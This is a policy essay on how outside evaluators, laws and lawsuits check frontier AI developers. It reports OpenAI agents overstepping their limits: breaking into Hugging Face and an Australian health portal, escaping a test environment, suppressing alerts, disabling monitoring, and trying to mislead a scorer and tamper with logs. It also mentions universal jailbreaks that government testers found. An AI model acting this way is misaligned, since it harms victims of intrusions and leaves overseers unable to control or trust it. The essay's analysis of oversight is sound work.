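Starting from claims rather than a list of documents lets Apollo ask what evidence would refute each claim and then request it. It also lets readers see which claims Apollo could not assess. The second and third claims are negative, and finding nothing is weak evidence for them unless the searchers would have noticed any subversion that occurred, so both depend heavily on the fourth. The first claim concerns a cause, so it can be assessed without observing a model misbehave. For example, Apollo could search the training records for cases where a model earned a high reward after deceiving someone.

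A problem outside the four claims may go unexamined. Much of the value of employee-level access comes from being able to stumble on something unexpected and follow it up. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026) lists what OpenAI will provide: relevant code and data, results of training runs with the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. But the agreement restricts access to particular models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

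Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule about conversations with employees is more unusual. Apollo can publish a point based on what an employee says only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

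This gives OpenAI some fair protection, because an engineer talking informally may be mistaken about another team's work. An attestation is also better evidence than a remark, because the company has to stand behind it. The right to report a refusal partly solves the problem of silence, because outsiders would at least know that Apollo had heard something worth confirming, though not what it was. An employee who sees OpenAI's lawyers checking their statement may also regret making it.

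METR plans to study OpenAI's largest training run to date that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR would set its own priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR asked for in October, when METR ideally wanted the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the monitoring system.

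Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Goodfire, which builds tools for interpreting what happens inside models, will analyse training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should probably not count it as a check on the company.

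The table compares the terms of all these engagements.

| Engagement | What the evaluators examine | What they can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four developers, February–March | Risk of rogue deployments | Best internal models, raw reasoning, answers to questions | Can redact, anonymise or leave silently, but not approve the report |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June | One model, mainly its capabilities | Model without guardrails, raw reasoning, answers to questions | Must approve the post |
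| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | Agents' conduct in a period OpenAI chose | Transcripts, over six days on site | Can redact; evaluators can say if anything important is missing |
| METR and Redwood, pilot at OpenAI | Monitoring system | Code, documents, some technical staff | Can redact, and evaluators cannot independently disclose it |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Risks, incidents and practices | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, with three exclusions | Narrow redactions that METR can criticise; no veto |
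| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, checkpoints, data and approved staff | Can redact confidential evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI, planned | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | Can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers approved in advance | Can redact confidential information |
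| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs | Models' internal workings | Can redact confidential information; work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so a worried employee is unlikely to come forward.

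Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. So even the embedded assessors probably could not settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company can set different terms for each assessor. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October have said they fear the company is retreating from the promise.

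OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that the attestation process lets them use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to what matters most for the key safety claims. That may be true of the claims OpenAI has agreed to test, and Apollo's terms are considerably better than those of the summer pilot. But they still give assessors less access than an employee, who does not normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

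### From access to evidence

Access is only the first of several steps before the public learns anything. Suppose an engagement covers half of a company's serious problems, the records available to evaluators contain evidence of 80% of those, the evaluators spot 60% of the problems evident in the records, and 90% of the problems they spot remain in the report after redaction. The public then learns of about 22% of the problems (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). In the earlier example, where 30% of safety claims were false, a clean report with this detection rate would lower the chance that a claim is false only to about 25%.

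Employee-level access might widen the scope to 90% of the problems, which would raise the detection rate to 39% and lower the chance that a problem exists despite a clean report to about 21%. If the evaluators could also spot 90% of what the records reveal, the figures would be 58% and 15%. These numbers are invented, and in practice the steps affect one another, since evaluators who can talk to staff freely also learn which records to ask for. But they illustrate why a clean report from six people with excellent access and little time might not be very reassuring.

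The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor must take on trust, and the summer engagements at OpenAI clearly belong near the bottom. They were short, and the evaluators relied on the company for the transcripts, the code and even the AI that did the reading. METR's team at Anthropic probably ranks higher, because it is there longer and has more ways to cross-check what it is told. A team that can compare a plan in one system with a training log in another and the engineers' description of both would be hard to deceive for long.

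A joint verification team admitted into the company would struggle to show that it had seen everything. Anthropic's staff did not know that their test machines were online, and a visitor with the same access might have made the same mistake. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators themselves noticed that data was missing, and OpenAI supplied more of it. If OpenAI had refused, the evaluators could have said so publicly but could not have forced the company to hand over the transcripts.

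## Evidence obtained by governments

Governments can sometimes force a company to hand over its records. Some developers also agree to let government scientists test their models, and a few laws require developers to report certain facts without being asked.

### Testing by agreement

In 2024, NIST, the US federal standards agency that houses CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the institute would work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's arrangements with both bodies voluntary and describes two pieces of work in some detail.

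CAISI had been evaluating what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as hacking and chemical and biological weapons for more than a year. In July 2025 it also tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

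At first, CAISI thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker. After more work, it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have called serious flaws harmless, which is another reason to ask how hard the testers tried.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off individual defences on request, which helps because one defence can hide a weakness in another from a tester who sees only the whole system.

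The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

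UK AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.3-Codex was less reassuring, since about ten hours of work produced a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. The two results do not show that safeguards got worse, because those against hacking and those against biological misuse may differ a great deal. But they suggest that months of improvement in one area may not carry over to another.

The public heard about both tests mainly from OpenAI, which could therefore leave out findings without needing a right to redact them. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST each published a short notice that referred readers to the blog posts of OpenAI and Anthropic, which has a similar arrangement. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also attributes the findings to the two companies. OpenAI's post describes many fixes but does not say whether any of the reported weaknesses remained.

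These agreements seem to work well when developers and governments want the same thing, as they usually do with security flaws. OpenAI received free help from specialists, and the governments learned how frontier systems fail. UK AISI gives the same two purposes for its work with developers. A finding that would delay a profitable launch would test the relationship more.

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can also decline to cooperate. The government body would then lose access to the prototypes, the versions without guardrails and the monitors' reasoning. It could still test the developer's released models, as METR did with DeepSeek's, but these tests would come too late to affect the release and would reveal little about internal deployment.

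### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires some disclosure. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted in 2025, the law requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to give any outside evaluator access.

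Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, which watchdogs can hardly see. But each company designs its own assessments, and even an expert might struggle to judge from a summary whether the tests were any good.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law's definition of such an incident covers four situations:

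- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

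By this definition, a company could lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably count only as deception. The outside investigators found that the agents tried to mislead the scorer and tamper with logs, which supports that reading, but the company could argue that this behaviour did not raise the risk of a catastrophe enough to require a report. The 15-day deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest break-ins, and the deadline would not have shortened that delay.

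SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

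These protections do little for civil society. They would cover an OpenAI safety researcher who took a concern to the Attorney General, but not one who took it to Apollo's embedded team or to a journalist. They apparently would not cover an embedded evaluator who is not the developer's employee either. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct to the government, but much worrying conduct in AI development may be legal.

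The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, the same amount as in the earlier example of a fine too small to deter concealment. The reports that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify companies. A watchdog therefore could not compare a company's public statements with what it told the state.

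New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The shorter deadline and dedicated office are improvements, but New York will also depend on companies to notice their own incidents.

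### The Australian health portal

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026. California alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data, according to IBTimes UK. Citations in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint show that the BBC and the New York Times covered the episode on 23 September, at least twelve weeks after the intrusion.

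Australian officials could examine their own server logs, but these would show only what arrived at the portal. OpenAI had the agent's instructions, its reasoning and a record of what else the agent had done that day. Officials would need this material to judge whether the agent had found the data by accident or sought it out, and whether it might try again.

SB 53 would have done little to help Australia, because its reports go to an office in California and an intrusion that injured nobody might not have been reportable. A foreign government also has limited power over records held in San Francisco.

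AI firms have often disclosed such episodes weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. When researchers found an episode first, civil society gave governments a lead they lacked.

By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). It was still searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for further incidents, and expected the work to take months. Until the search is over, neither the company nor any government can say how many other portals its agents entered.

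### California's case against OpenAI

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he served a subpoena on the 30th. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. Infobae notes that the announcement set no public deadline and did not list the documents the state wanted. The state sued on 16 November.

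No court has tested the allegations. The California Department of Justice makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the state thinks they are true but does not claim first-hand knowledge. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state drew on published reports, including OpenAI's own disclosures, and on what the company had told the Attorney General's office. The table shows where the information behind each main allegation came from and what could confirm it.

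| Allegation | Main source | Possible evidence outside OpenAI's control |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Public reports | Hugging Face's own records |
| OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it | OpenAI's account | Hugging Face knows when it made contact, but not what OpenAI already knew |
| Agents got into code repositories, websites and Australian government data | Incidents identified by OpenAI and third parties | The victims' logs |
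| Agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | A report OpenAI published in October | Very little |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | What OpenAI told the Attorney General's office | Only the victims' logs, where an agent reached someone else's system |
| OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety | The state's inference | Testimony from former staff |

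The evidence about the attack itself is the strongest because the victim, Hugging Face, kept its own records. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. A court could compare these with OpenAI's logs, and neither company could easily alter both sets of records.

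The figure of 80 is the state's most important contribution to public knowledge. IBTimes UK reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, which would mean the company had mentioned more than 50 to investigators but not to the public. According to the state, KPBS reports, the figure also exceeds what outside researchers had found. OpenAI had published a new framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", so a gap this large two months later needs explaining.

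The two counts may differ for innocent reasons. They may use different definitions, or OpenAI may have wanted to finish examining an incident, or to warn its victim, before publishing. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that stole a password might each count as one incident. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could easily give readers a more alarming impression than the evidence supports.

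The figure also comes from OpenAI. The state obtained a fuller statement than the public had, but it did not count the incidents itself. The true number could be higher, since OpenAI had not finished its review and the state says the company refused to describe in detail all the incidents it knew about. Investigators would need the underlying logs, or at least a random sample of them, to find out.

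Another allegation shows what such records might add. According to the state's account, as summarised by IBTimes UK, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had already strengthened its security. OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this is right, OpenAI could truthfully have claimed that day to detect escapes quickly, but not to contain them quickly.

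OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The objection is partly fair, because Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their AI systems broke into places they should not have. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well. But a court cannot tell from competitors' similar problems whether OpenAI took reasonable care or described its precautions honestly.

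Myrow reports that OpenAI responded to the charge of stonewalling by saying it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state complained that OpenAI had left "detailed questions" unanswered. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can give several briefings and still withhold the documents that would let investigators check them. A briefing is closer to an evaluator's questionnaire than to compelled evidence, because the company chooses what to say.

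A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring. He also said that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that the public may see much less if the parties settle before trial.

The financial penalties alone may matter little. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the total would be $400,000. Infobae reports that OpenAI's search of its own records costs more than $500,000 a day. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for instance, each person who relied on a misleading statement. The greater threats are probably the state's demand that OpenAI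 give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, reported by the Associated Press, and its request for changes to OpenAI's testing.

### Inquiries by other authorities

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, reports that a senior official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Singh calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Because the investigation covers the whole industry, it could show whether OpenAI is typical, which California's case against one company cannot. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

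Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, leads a group from 15 states that has asked OpenAI for information about the attack and, according to Myrow, demanded that the company preserve its records. The demand is a modest step, but any later investigation will depend on it. Logs are expensive to store and companies routinely delete them, so the evidence may be gone by the time a regulator knows what to ask for.

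### Where state evidence falls short

Public authorities have moved more slowly than the technology. California's suit came four months after the attack, and a trial could be years away. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced every model involved, along with much of the monitoring that failed. A court order could still govern how OpenAI tests later models, but only if it describes the required safeguards in terms that fit systems not yet built. The voluntary work was much faster. CAISI reported its attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws a day later.

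The authorities that can compel evidence tend to have fewer people who can interpret it. CAISI and UK AISI employ specialists in machine learning and security but rely on developers' consent. An attorney general can issue subpoenas but has an office staffed mostly by lawyers. If OpenAI handed California all 50 petabytes, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 15 months. OpenAI itself is using some 7,000 specialised chips to search them. The state would have to ask for a sample, and would need experts to choose it.

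Without such people, governments can get even basic facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July that went on to attack Hugging Face. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. This may be only a press officer's slip, but it wrongly attributes the failure to a public product, and safeguards on public products would not have stopped an internal test from going wrong.

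OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. That is probably true of most states. But CAISI now tests by agreement with developers, so if its work replaced the duties states impose on developers, the examiners might have more expertise but less power.

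A dispute over SB 53 raised the same issue. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports an allegation by Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped draft the law, that OpenAI asked California's governor to exempt companies from all of the law's requirements if they work with the federal government on evaluation. OpenAI denies opposing the law and says it only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. SB 53 as enacted contains no such general exemption.

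Governments also publish less of what they learn than one might expect. Developers wrote the main public accounts of the 2025 tests, and SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. Some of this secrecy keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses. Even so, the public learned of the 80 incidents only because the state went to court. If OpenAI had satisfactorily answered all the state's questions, the figure might have stayed unpublished, and customers could not have acted on it.

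Independence is hardest to judge from outside. NIST describes CAISI's work as helping to protect American AI innovations and assisting American developers, a reasonable goal but an awkward one for an examiner. The federal government has also resisted calls to slow AI development. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an order last year aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Some federal agencies also buy the models, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a customer's interests can affect an official judgement about a developer.

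California has a financial stake too. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. This stake did not stop the state's Attorney General from suing, but it may matter more when the state decides whether to settle, because an order strict enough to slow OpenAI's research could also reduce the state's revenue.

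## Arrangements that join civil society and the state

Several arrangements are meant to combine governments' legal powers with outside evaluators' expertise. They differ in who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, who may see the evidence, who may publish it, and who can punish a developer that fails or refuses the check.

### Endorsement: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump calls the accord morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

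The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main promises. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. "An independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess the monitoring, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports. So the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, and the auditor reports to the developer's board. None of these promises entitles the government or the public to a copy of the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and that the companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves.

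A company could keep its promise with a very limited evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, got only four, and narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a financial interest in the answer, but the accord does let each company decide whether its own auditor is competent.

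The government has since added some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The companies face no penalty for missing a date, but outsiders could notice if they do.

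A public promise may also have some indirect legal force. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one might face a claim under the kind of unfair competition law that California has used against OpenAI, though commissioning even a weak audit would probably be enough to avoid such a claim.

The accord's steps could still become law, since its signers accept that codifying them may eventually make sense. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, will consult public interest groups, among others, and report within 120 days. This barely amounts to joint verification, because the state has so far provided only a ceremony and a timetable.

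### Delegation: the Scale AI agreement

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) chose a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes Scale as the first outside evaluator with this authority. The institute and Scale would design the tests together, Scale would run them, and developers of any size could volunteer their models for testing. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and probably still not meet demand.

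Each developer could decide whether to share its results with the institute, so a developer with a bad result could withhold it and appear never to have taken the test, as in Dye's model. Scale's example subjects were mathematics, reasoning and coding, and results in these are weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

Scale mainly sold AI training data, so its customers included companies whose models it might test. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Some of Meta's competitors then did less business with Scale. It is unclear how much testing, if any, the agreement produced. A tester half owned by one developer would have struggled to persuade the others to hand over unreleased models, and few people would have trusted its tests of Meta's models. Such an agreement could guard against this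 by ending automatically if a developer buys a stake in the tester.

### Licensing: California's law and the FRONTIER Act

A government can license several testers to avoid relying on one. An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted the idea for two years and sets it out in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve, and competing licensed bodies check whether they do. In Fathom's version, companies choose whether to take part, and those that pass gain a mark of trust and a clearer legal position.

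California adopted a mild form of this when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January version, names Fathom as the bill's source. That version would have created a state commission on AI safety, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising verifiers and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

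The law, which *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls a first-in-the-nation framework, does not require developers to hire a verifier. Those that hire one may pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The verifier must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods and funding, but does not have to report what it found at any company.

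The law gives developers one reason to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That may persuade some developers to hire a verifier, but it may also lead them to choose one that seldom finds problems.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme, and Virginia has chosen a study.

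The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest AI developers to retain a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would apply to companies that in the past three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it, although the bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations.

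The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, including those for internal deployment. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to report any important limit on what it saw. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could no longer keep an adverse finding from the government by redacting it or letting a contract lapse.

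The public would see less. The developer would publish each report within 30 days and could redact trade secrets and several other kinds of information. It would have to describe and justify what it removed. If the U.S. attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it. The bill does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary agrees that it is too broad.

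Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a new violation. In the earlier example, where concealment was worth $100 million and the chance of detection was 80%, the expected fines at the maximum rate would exceed the gain after 125 days. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

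The bill would also fix a weakness in SB 53 by requiring developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, which would let watchdogs and victims alert the regulator directly. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could ignore the public's.

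A more serious problem is that the duty to retain a verifier would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on the work, so an administration that disliked the system could stop it by never issuing a licence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would meanwhile stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The summary says the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If no licence were issued, the country could have neither the state rules nor the federal verifiers.

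LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no progress on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January unless it passes first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would override only less strict state laws. The Democrats won at least 259 House seats in November, enough to pass such a bill but not to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes if every member votes.

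### Mandate: annual audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo annual independent audits. NPR reported around the end of September that no law yet mandated third-party evaluations. Both may be true, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures without testing any of its models.

The FRONTIER Act would similarly require developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years to hire an auditor every year. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor could see any records and question any staff reasonably necessary for the job, though the developer could ban copying and limit note-taking. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

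An audit like this checks only whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, so a company with a vague framework would find it easy to pass. The bill tries to prevent this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and having licensed verifiers judge whether the very largest developers' precautions are good enough. Without a standard of this kind, compulsory audits would strengthen the incentive SB 53 already gives companies to promise less.

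### Statutory partnership: the EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act gives outside experts a formal role in its enforcement. The European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons. It can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work.

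The Commission can require documents from the developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand technical access, including to source code. A developer that refuses, or that breaks its duties under the Act, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. These powers took effect only in August 2026.

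This is the only one of these arrangements in which the developer neither chooses nor pays the checker. The panel still falls well short of the public interest group that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted as a third player, because the Commission picks its members and decides what to do about an alert, and the panel cannot take a developer to court. A watchdog without a seat on the panel depends on a member to take up its lead. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that it reaches a model that a company uses only in its San Francisco offices.

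The EU AI Act itself does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. The accompanying Code of Practice specifies when independent assessments are required, but developers can choose not to sign it (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who may see the evidence | Who may publish | Who can enforce |
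|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Auditor and the developer's board | Developer decides | Nobody directly |
| Scale AI agreement | US AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Scale, and the institute if the developer agreed | Developer decided whether to share results | Nobody |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer may pay | Whoever the developer agrees to show | Verifier reports only on itself | State can suspend the verifier |
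| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | Developer | Auditor; officials mostly see a redacted report | Developer, with redactions | Federal and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | Verifier and federal officials | Developer, with redactions that officials can review | The same attorneys general; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
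| EU AI Act | Commission | EU | Commission and its experts | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Commission |

### Competition among verifiers

Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, so there is good reason to have several verifiers. If a law fixed one method, it might be out of date within a year, and developers could train their models to pass it. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom adds that verifiers can improve their methods as they compete, and that the government can revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Verifiers with different methods may also catch different faults. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told NPR that he estimates there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, but guaranteed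 demand might attract more.

The problem is that developers would be the verifiers' customers. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Like the polluting plants in Gujarat, a developer that can choose its own verifier has a strong incentive to look for the most lenient one.

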